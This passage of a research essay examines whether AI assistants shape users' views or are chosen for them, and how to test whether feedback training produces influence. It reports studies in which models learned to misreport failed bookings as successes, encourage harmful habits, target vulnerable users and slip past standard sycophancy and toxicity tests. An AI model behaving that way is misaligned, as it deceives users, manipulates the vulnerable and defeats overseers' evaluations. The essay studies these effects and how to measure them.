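Every participant used ChatGPT, so the overall rise could include changes that would have happened anyway. Comparing personal with non-personal conversations gives better evidence. A month of personal conversations raised the share of participants who would pick a chatbot by almost 13 points relative to non-personal ones.

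Random assignment should have given the three groups similar starting preferences, but the table's first column of figures shows that 31.6% of the personal group already favoured a chatbot, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 327 people in each, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 trials. Dropout may have reintroduced selection, since only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey remained in the analysis. People who disliked confiding in a machine had more reason to quit if the researchers had told them to do it every day, and their leaving would produce a personal group that favoured chatbots more from the start.

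Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which removes the part of the imbalance they measured. The adjustment doesn't help if the people who quit would also have changed less than those who stayed. Publishing the first-survey answers of everyone assigned to each group, including those who left, would show whether dropout caused the imbalance. The shift towards AI is probably real, since the open-ended group moved in the same direction, but it may be smaller than 13 points.

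The researchers also looked for behaviours that correlated with the shift. People who received more validation from ChatGPT were more likely to want a chatbot afterwards, but so were people who shared more of their problems. The researchers didn't assign either behaviour, so these correlations also don't establish cause. People who were already warming to AI may have confided in it more and received more validation in return.

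### When users change the assistant

This section has so far assumed that the assistant stays the same while people choose it, leave it or change their minds. But if companies train the assistant on users' reactions, users can also change the assistant. The two can then come to agree because the assistant has changed to match its users.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) begins with evidence that political groups choose different models. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid people for accurate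 answers. With only two assistants, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each group chose the assistant their group favored, compared with 70% in the opening example.

In 71% of choices studied by Törnberg and colleagues, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four. Brand loyalty explains only part of this, because the rate, calculated from the reported figures, was about 77% when people saw the models' names and about 65% when they saw neutral labels. The researchers note that a repeated choice may reflect habit, quality or political fit.

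They then tested whether the audience could shape the model. They made two identical copies of each of three open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B). Simulated users, whose preferences came from real opinion polls, judged the copies' answers to 500 political questions. 90% of these users were Democrats for one copy, and 90% were Republicans for the other. The researchers then trained each copy on its audience's judgments.

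On 160 questions not used in training, the two Qwen copies chose different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the GPT-OSS copies and 12% for the Mistral copies. The researchers repeated the training five times per model, and each time the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. For Qwen, this difference also appeared on whole subjects left out of training, such as foreign policy. It appeared less reliably for the other two models.

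Some of the disagreement between copies is noise, since two training runs never produce quite the same model. A further experiment with a smaller version of Qwen gives a rough estimate of this noise. Its copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the same mixed population. So the audience accounted for most of the disagreement, at least in that model, although the researchers ran each condition only once.

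The study makes it plausible that users can make assistants diverge, but it doesn't show that this has happened in real products. An audience split 90 to 10 would push a model about four times as hard as the 60 to 40 split that the choice experiment suggests. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

An assistant can also shift its answers towards a user's views without any retraining. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports that models adapt their answers to the apparent identity of the person asking, enough to distort standard tests of political bias. This complicates studies that use transcripts. If people who received conservative answers later hold conservative views, the answers may have persuaded them, or the model may have inferred views they already held and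 answered to match.

### A loop in which no user changes

To see what happens when sorting and training continue together, Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, all placed on a political scale from −1 to 1. In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and each model then moves according to

new position = old position + 0.05 × (average feedback − old position) − 0.01 × old position

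The first adjustment pulls the model towards its own audience, and the second pulls it back towards the centre, as a company's other training might. A model at 0.1 whose audience averages 0.3 moves to 0.109. This change affects which users it attracts in the next round.

Over 100 rounds, small differences between the models grew, and so did the differences between their audiences. The models mostly kept their original order, with a correlation of 0.974 between their first and last positions. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from a random mixture of users, the models stayed close together. The growth also depended on how sensitive users were to political fit, and the main simulation used a value near the top of the range the choice experiment supports. The researchers haven't tested whether real users would notice and respond to the kind of differences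 that feedback creates.

The users in this simulation never change their views. Yet surveys every few rounds would show each model's audience becoming more alike and more closely matched to the model, just as they would if the model were converting its users. Recording each person's views, and the date and direction of each change in the model, would show whether users had been converted.

### Reinforcing spirals

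Media researchers have worked on the same ambiguity for much longer. *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement* describes two traditional explanations for a link between the news people follow and what they believe. Either the news influences their beliefs, or they select news that fits what they already believe. The paper notes that newer theories combine the two.

The best known model combining selection and influence is from Slater (2014), in *Reinforcing Spirals Model*. People select media that fit their attitudes, and those media then affect their attitudes, which guide what they select next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the idea to AI assistants. They argue that someone who keeps returning to the same kind of content may have a taste formed by earlier exposure rather than a fixed one. Similarly, a user's next question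 may partly reflect the assistant's last answer. In Folk and Dunn's 12-month panel, loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. A spiral would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit it too.

The word "spiral" suggests that attitudes become ever more extreme. They needn't. Long (2023) argues that Slater's model can explain why attitudes stay stable. Take the man who shouted at his sister, and suppose that he is 10 points surer that she was to blame than he would be after calming down completely. Left alone, he loses a fifth of this extra certainty each month. But he keeps discussing the quarrel with an assistant, and the surer he is, the more one-sided the replies he seeks out:

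slant of replies = 0.5 × extra certainty now

extra certainty next month = 0.8 × extra certainty now + 0.3 × slant of replies

The 0.5 stands for selection and the 0.3 for influence. Multiplied together, they add 0.15 to the 0.8, so he keeps 95% of his extra certainty each month. After a year he has 5.4 points left. He would have had 0.7 if he had never used the assistant, so the loop has kept him 4.7 points surer, even though his certainty has fallen. He would become steadily more extreme only if the product of selection and influence were more than 0.2.

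### Whether the either-or question still has an answer

In a loop like this one, those 4.7 points cannot be divided between selection and influence. He would end the year at 0.7 if the replies had no effect on him, and also if he received neutral replies no matter how sure he was. Removing either cause removes all 4.7 points, so their shares would add up to 200%.

Other questions still have definite answers. One is what the man would believe if the same assistant had given him neutral replies, which is the question used to define influence. The answer depends on how long the neutral replies last. Neutral replies for only the first month would leave him 1.5 points less sure at the end of that month, and about 0.9 points less sure at the end of the year if he then went back to his usual habits. Neutral replies all year would leave him the full 4.7 points less sure by then. A short trial can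 therefore measure influence correctly and still greatly understate the effect of a year of use.

A company accused of hardening its users' opinions might reply that the users chose an assistant that already agreed with them. That would be a good defence in the opening example, where people's choices alone produced the 70%. It fails in the man's case because the agreement he sought out also kept him angry. Evidence that users chose assistants that suit them counts against influence only when those choices account for the whole effect.

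An assistant's replies can affect people's views, and those views can affect which replies they seek, so the two can form a loop. Researchers can measure the first effect by assigning replies at random and the second by letting people choose. Shi and colleagues did both within a few minutes by recording each person's choice, overriding it at random for some people and then asking for the next choice. Repeating this every month with the same people, and continuing to survey those who leave, would show whether the loop fades, keeps people's views where they are or grows.

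## Testing whether training produced the influence

Suppose a randomized trial shows that an assistant makes people more sure of themselves in quarrels. Random assignment rules out selection, but three explanations remain. The model may have picked up flattery from its training text, the company may have decided to make it supportive, or users' ratings may have rewarded replies that changed their minds. Only the last is learned influence. To tell them apart, researchers have to test how the effect changes when training changes, and which users it affects.

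### What learned influence would look like

Learned influence should grow as training on users' reactions proceeds. Each update makes well-rated replies slightly more common, so a late checkpoint should influence people more than an early one. A company could test this by randomly assigning each volunteer to one of five checkpoints and measuring their beliefs before and after a chat. If the effect exists before the company starts using ratings and stays the same afterwards, the ratings didn't produce it.

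The growth of an influence during training does little on its own to prove that the influence was rewarded, because training can also strengthen behaviour that nobody rewarded. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a model was trained by self-distillation, which teaches it to reply as it would have if it had already seen a comment on its reply. The training used 20 harmful requests that the model at first refused or answered safely, and simulated users praised its refusals in their comments. Yet over successive rounds, the share of other harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 31% to as much as 55%. Self-distillation isn't reinforcement learning, but anyone who saw only this increase might have concluded that users were encouraging harmful replies.

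Learned influence should also push users towards whatever state raises the reward, so its direction should depend on which reaction the company rewarded. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The models trained on hearts learned to say goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A model rewarded for long conversations would presumably have learned the opposite. If two models differ only in which reaction earned the reward, and they move users in different directions, the reward is the likely cause.

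Influence can match reward simply because good replies improve both users' state and their ratings. A clear explanation of a blood test, for example, leaves someone less worried and earns a thumbs-up. A match is therefore stronger evidence that training produced the influence when it is odd, like the goodbyes, than when most people would like the reply anyway.

The influence should be concentrated in users on whom it pays. If flattery raises ratings from some people and lowers them from others, a model earns the most by telling them apart. But an untargeted reply can also have concentrated effects, since the same words may convince a lonely person and leave someone else unmoved. Researchers can check for targeting by sending the assistant identical messages with different details about the user and comparing the replies. Models also adapt to users for reasons that have nothing to do with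 ratings, so the useful quantity is how much the difference between the replies grew during training:

learned targeting = (difference after user-feedback training) − (difference before it)

Finally, if the user-feedback reward produced the influence, the influence should shrink when the company retrains the model without that reward. Meta's three versions allow this kind of comparison because they differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI published no such comparison for its withdrawn GPT-4o update.

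However, removing a reward also affects how much the model improves on its other goals. In Meta's runs, the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the middle weight on hearts and 16% at the highest. A model retrained without hearts has therefore had more effective training in helpfulness, which could itself make it less flattering. A company could reduce this effect by replacing the user ratings with an equally weighted reward based on paid annotators' judgments. It should also repeat each training run several times to average out random differences between runs.

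Even a clear retraining result doesn't establish that training rewarded the influence itself, because retraining removes the reward for flattery that people enjoyed along with any reward for changing their minds. If the ratings rewarded flattery only because people enjoyed it, the influence was a side effect.

### A demonstration with simulated users

Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn harmful and targeted behaviour from user feedback. They built four environments from about 128,000 opening situations:

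- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a problem such as gambling or violent urges and hopes the chatbot will approve.
- In *booking-assistance*, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or skipping medication.
- In *political-questions*, a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals his own opinion.

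The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

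Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets, the model called her plan clever. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Only *action-advice* closely resembles learned influence as defined here. In *therapy-talk* and *political-questions*, users already wanted approval, so the model could earn high ratings without changing anyone. In *action-advice*, users were undecided about a harmful action. A language model estimated from the conversation how likely the user was to go ahead, and users who did had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The trained model left out the drawbacks and greatly increased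 the share of users who went ahead, so it earned reward by changing what people did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it was unrealistic for harmful actions to lead consistently to happier users.

### Two users in a hundred

The researchers then made most *therapy-talk* users harder to exploit. These users were independent and rewarded sound advice. A minority were still described in their character sketches as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for approving of harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while treating the rest appropriately.

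The model could learn to target vulnerable users without being told they were "gullible". In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable, and the researchers changed the clues that identified them. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the sketches called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the original description may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so the model had to tell them apart by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

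The colour experiment is the strongest evidence that ratings produced the targeting, because nothing in ordinary text would teach a model to encourage gambling among people who like red. A company could run a similar test by randomly giving each training conversation one of two meaningless labels, and counting users' ratings towards the reward only in conversations with the first label. After training, it could send the model the same messages with each label. Since the labels were random, consistent differences between the replies would come from the ratings. The test would understate the effect of the ratings, because some of what the model learned under one label would carry over to the other.

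### What the standard evaluations missed

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other measures whether it praises a poem, argument or piece of mathematics more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test measures how offensively a model completes unfinished sentences.

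Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. When 2% of the *therapy-talk* users in training were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before training. This makes sense, since factual quiz questions don't resemble a gullible person's request for permission to gamble.

Adding ordinary safety data to training made detection harder. The models scored better on the benchmarks, but their behaviour in *therapy-talk* hardly improved, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training examples. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In *booking-assistance*, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

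A language model that read the conversations could recognise open encouragement of violence or theft but often missed subtle nudging. This check also needs conversations like those from training, which outsiders don't have. The trained model's written reasoning was also unreliable as a guide, because the model almost always justified harmful advice there by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

### Evidence from real users

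Simulation can't show how many real users reward replies that harm them, or whether a model could recognise those users from ordinary messages. The simulated feedback was also far more plentiful than real feedback, because every conversation received a score.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with real people. Williams and colleagues say this would be very costly and might be unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' judgments led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study is evidence that models can learn to exploit human feedback, but it tested whether people accepted wrong answers and did not measure changes in users' moods or values.

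In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, talked to the trained models and the original model without knowing which was which. On scales from 1 to 10, the trained models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking. Among replies of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100.

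Ratings from real people can therefore make a model more flattering. The increase was modest, however, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models changed their users. People rated a version trained on their own past ratings only 1.5 points higher than one trained on everyone's. This is some evidence against strong targeting of individuals, at least with so little data on each person, but the shared model could still have learned to respond to clues in a user's messages.

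At Meta, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where influence might matter most. But people already left more hearts in such conversations, so the increases don't show that the model had learned to exploit anyone.

*PRISM-X* also had GPT-4o imitate each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the experiment in the same overall order as real users did, but for a given conversation topic they picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. They were also much more sycophantic towards the assistant, scoring 3.41 out of 10 against 1.18 for real users. When real users became more sycophantic, the assistant tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, whereas with simulated users it became less so.

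These simulations were better at predicting averages than individuals, and targeting depends on individuals. Simulators may improve. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train them to write messages that a judge can't distinguish from those of the real user. But a simulator that writes like a lonely person may not accurately predict what would change that person's mind.

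### The arithmetic of targeting

Suppose an assistant shifts 2% of its users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and leaves everyone else alone. The average shift is

0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points

If answers have a standard deviation of 20, the formula used earlier for the OpenAI–MIT trial gives

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 0.4)² = 39,200

where an arm is one of the two groups being compared. Among the affected users alone, the shift is the full 20 points, and the same formula gives about 16 people per arm. Mixing in unaffected users makes the average shift 50 times smaller, and the required sample grows by the square of that.

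Counting only people who moved a long way would still require a large sample. If changes follow a bell curve, comparing the share of people in each arm who moved more than 40 points would take about 50,000 people per arm.

Finding the affected group, even roughly, helps a great deal. The table assumes that researchers flag users in advance and run the trial only on them.

| Flagged users who are really affected | Average shift among flagged users | People needed per arm |
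|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 16 |
| 50% | 10 points | 63 |
| 20% | 4 points | 392 |
| 2% (no better than chance) | 0.4 points | 39,200 |

If 20% of the users a company flagged were actually affected, a trial of flagged users would need one hundredth as many people as a trial that drew from all users. If the company flagged every affected user, it would be flagging 10% of all users, so it would have to screen 3,920 people to find the 392 needed for each arm.

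### Choosing the group in advance

Researchers may keep dividing users by age, mood, politics and so on until some group shows an effect. If they test 40 independent groups at the 5% significance level and there is no real influence, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%.

Researchers can limit false alarms by naming the groups before the trial. With ten groups, they can require a significance level of 0.5% for each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For the 20-point shift, this raises the required sample only from 16 to about 27 per arm in each group. If researchers don't know which groups to name, they can look for affected groups in one half of the users and then test their single best guess on the other half. They must define the groups using information from before the trial, because the assistant may change what people later reveal about themselves.

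The definition of learned influence also suggests which users to look for. They are the ones whose ratings rise most when the assistant influences them. For each user, a company can calculate

predicted gain = expected rating of an influencing reply − expected rating of a plain reply

The reward model can supply these predictions. Meta's reward model used up to ten earlier turns of conversation, so it could score the same reply differently for different people. The company would flag the 2% of users with the largest gain, and would write down this rule before looking at any beliefs or moods. This method could pick up an unexpected clue, such as a favourite colour, that a list of groups based on psychology would miss.

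People with a large predicted gain may just be easier to influence. To test this, the company should randomly assign the flagged users either to the current assistant or to one trained without user ratings. If training on user ratings taught the current assistant to target these users, the other assistant should influence them less. This test is also easier to defend ethically than one that gives some users a more manipulative assistant, because it gives half of the most exposed users one that is likely to be safer.

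### Predicting preferences before release

Trials like these come after the company has already trained a model that may influence people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, proposes a way to predict the influence of a recommender before anyone uses it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered users and what the users chose.
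2. Train a network to infer each user's preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network learns by predicting the next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. Simulate the candidate recommender. The network predicts a choice, adds it to the user's history, updates the preferences, and repeats.
4. Do the same with a recommender that picks at random. This gives the natural-drift baseline.

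The researchers then compare the two futures with

gap = Σ E[x · u(candidate) − x · u(baseline)]

where x is a list of numbers describing an item that the user chose, and u is a list describing the user's preferences. Multiplying them gives the item's value to that user, and Σ adds up the differences over time. If a video is worth 0.9 to the person the recommender has produced, but would have been worth 0.2 to the same person after natural drift, it adds 0.7 to the gap. A large gap means that people enjoy what they are getting mainly because the recommender has changed them.

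Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over the long run scored 7.49 by the preferences it had created and −1.09 by the baseline preferences, a gap of 8.58. A recommender that considered only the next choice had a gap of 3.70. When the researchers added the baseline preferences and users' initial preferences to the long-run training objective, engagement fell to 5.28, but the gap shrank to 0.71.

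These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead used preferences estimated by the trained network, the unpenalized long-run recommender's gap was about 3.5 instead of 8.6. The estimates still ranked that recommender as worse than the penalized one, but missed more than half of the shift. A company might therefore use the method to choose between candidates, but a low predicted gap wouldn't show that a candidate was safe.

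The simulated users also followed a rule from economics in which people adopt preferences that are convenient for them, while real users may change in less orderly ways. The researchers chose conditions that would reward manipulation.

Companies have enough data to attempt this with real people. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a user model, built from the records of 2.5 million people, that predicts whether they will like, share or dislike the next item. A company can check such predictions against what people did, but it can't check the preferences behind them unless it also asks users about those preferences.

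### Changes that users want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that natural drift is the wrong standard because some users welcome changes to their preferences. For example, a user might dislike mushrooms but wish he liked them. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would score badly against Carroll's baseline, even though it did what he wanted. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system must learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences, and could ask for consent before changing what they like.

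This is a strong objection to treating every departure from natural drift as harm. Carroll and colleagues partly accept it, since they call their baseline cautious and expect it to penalize some harmless recommenders. But whether users welcome a change doesn't determine whether training produced it. Training on ratings could teach an assistant to calm people down, and that would be learned influence even if every user was grateful.

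Meta-preferences are also open to influence, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. After a month of flattery, the man who shouted at his sister may well say he is glad to be surer of himself. Researchers should ask people before the first conversation how they would like to change, if at all. They can then report wanted and unwanted changes separately.

### Whether a changed mind earns a better rating

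Much of the recommender method doesn't transfer to chatbots. A recommender chooses from a known set of items, while an assistant can write anything, including tactics that don't appear in its past records. A single thumbs-up is also weak evidence of what a person believes. The random baseline doesn't transfer either, and a better baseline for measuring the effect of user-feedback training is the same model trained without it.

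The idea of judging a reply by the preferences of an unchanged user does transfer, and it addresses the gap left by retraining:

rating = rating from an unchanged user + extra rating because the user changed

If the second term is zero, ratings don't reward changing users' minds, though they may reward flattery. Neither the thumbs-up ratings on flagged Claude conversations nor Cheng's experiments separated the two terms.

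An experiment could estimate the second term by changing people's beliefs independently of the reply. Suppose people describe a quarrel to the assistant, and all receive a reply saying they were right. Before rating the reply, a random half read a short note about how people misjudge each other's motives. The note doesn't mention the assistant. If it lowers their average certainty that they were right from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and their average rating of the reply from 80 to 77 out of 100, then each one-point increase in certainty raises the rating by about 3 points.

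The note might also lower ratings directly, by making a one-sided reply look careless. To check, researchers could repeat the experiment with people who had already made up their minds and whose certainty the note doesn't affect. If their ratings also fall, the note is lowering ratings in some way other than by changing people's certainty.

A company could then subtract the extra rating from the assistant's reward and retrain it. If the assistant's influence shrank, training had been rewarding it partly for changing users. If its influence stayed the same, the influence was probably incidental to what training rewarded.

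### What each explanation predicts

Deliberate design is the hardest explanation to separate from learned influence when a company builds its aim into the reward. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gave simulated recommenders incentives designed to shift users' political beliefs. An effect produced this way could also grow across checkpoints and shrink after retraining. The company's records would show whether somebody chose the direction of the influence or it came from users' ratings.

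The table therefore assumes that a deliberate design comes from instructions or a separate stage of training. It also assumes that only one explanation applies at a time, although several may apply to a real product. "Developer only" means that outsiders can't run the test on a commercial assistant, though they could run it on an open model they train themselves.

| Test | Selection | Incidental influence | Deliberate design | Learned influence | Who can run it |
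|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assign people to this assistant or another | No effect | Effect | Effect | Effect | Anyone |
| Randomly assign people to checkpoints from user-feedback training | No effect at any checkpoint | Usually present from the start, but grows if ratings reward pleasant flattery | Appears when the company adds the design | Grows as training proceeds | Developer only |
| Reward a different user reaction | No effect | Direction stays the same, unless ratings had produced the behaviour | Direction stays the same | Direction follows the new reward | Developer only |
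| Send the same messages with different user details | Any differences between replies change nobody | Differences exist before user-feedback training | Differences follow the company's instructions | Differences grow in training, for users whose ratings rise | Anyone can compare replies, but only the developer can compare them with earlier checkpoints |
| Run a trial on users with the largest predicted gain | No effect | No special link with predicted gain, unless these users are easier to influence | Concentrated only if the company intended it | Larger effect than in other users, and smaller with a model trained without ratings | Developer only |
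| Retrain without the user-feedback reward | No effect before or after | Remains, unless ratings had rewarded pleasant flattery | Remains | Shrinks | Developer only |
| Change beliefs separately and compare ratings of the same reply | No prediction | A changed belief adds nothing to the rating | No prediction | A changed belief raises the rating | Anyone |
| Retrain after subtracting the extra rating from changed users | No effect before or after | Remains | Remains | Shrinks | Developer only |
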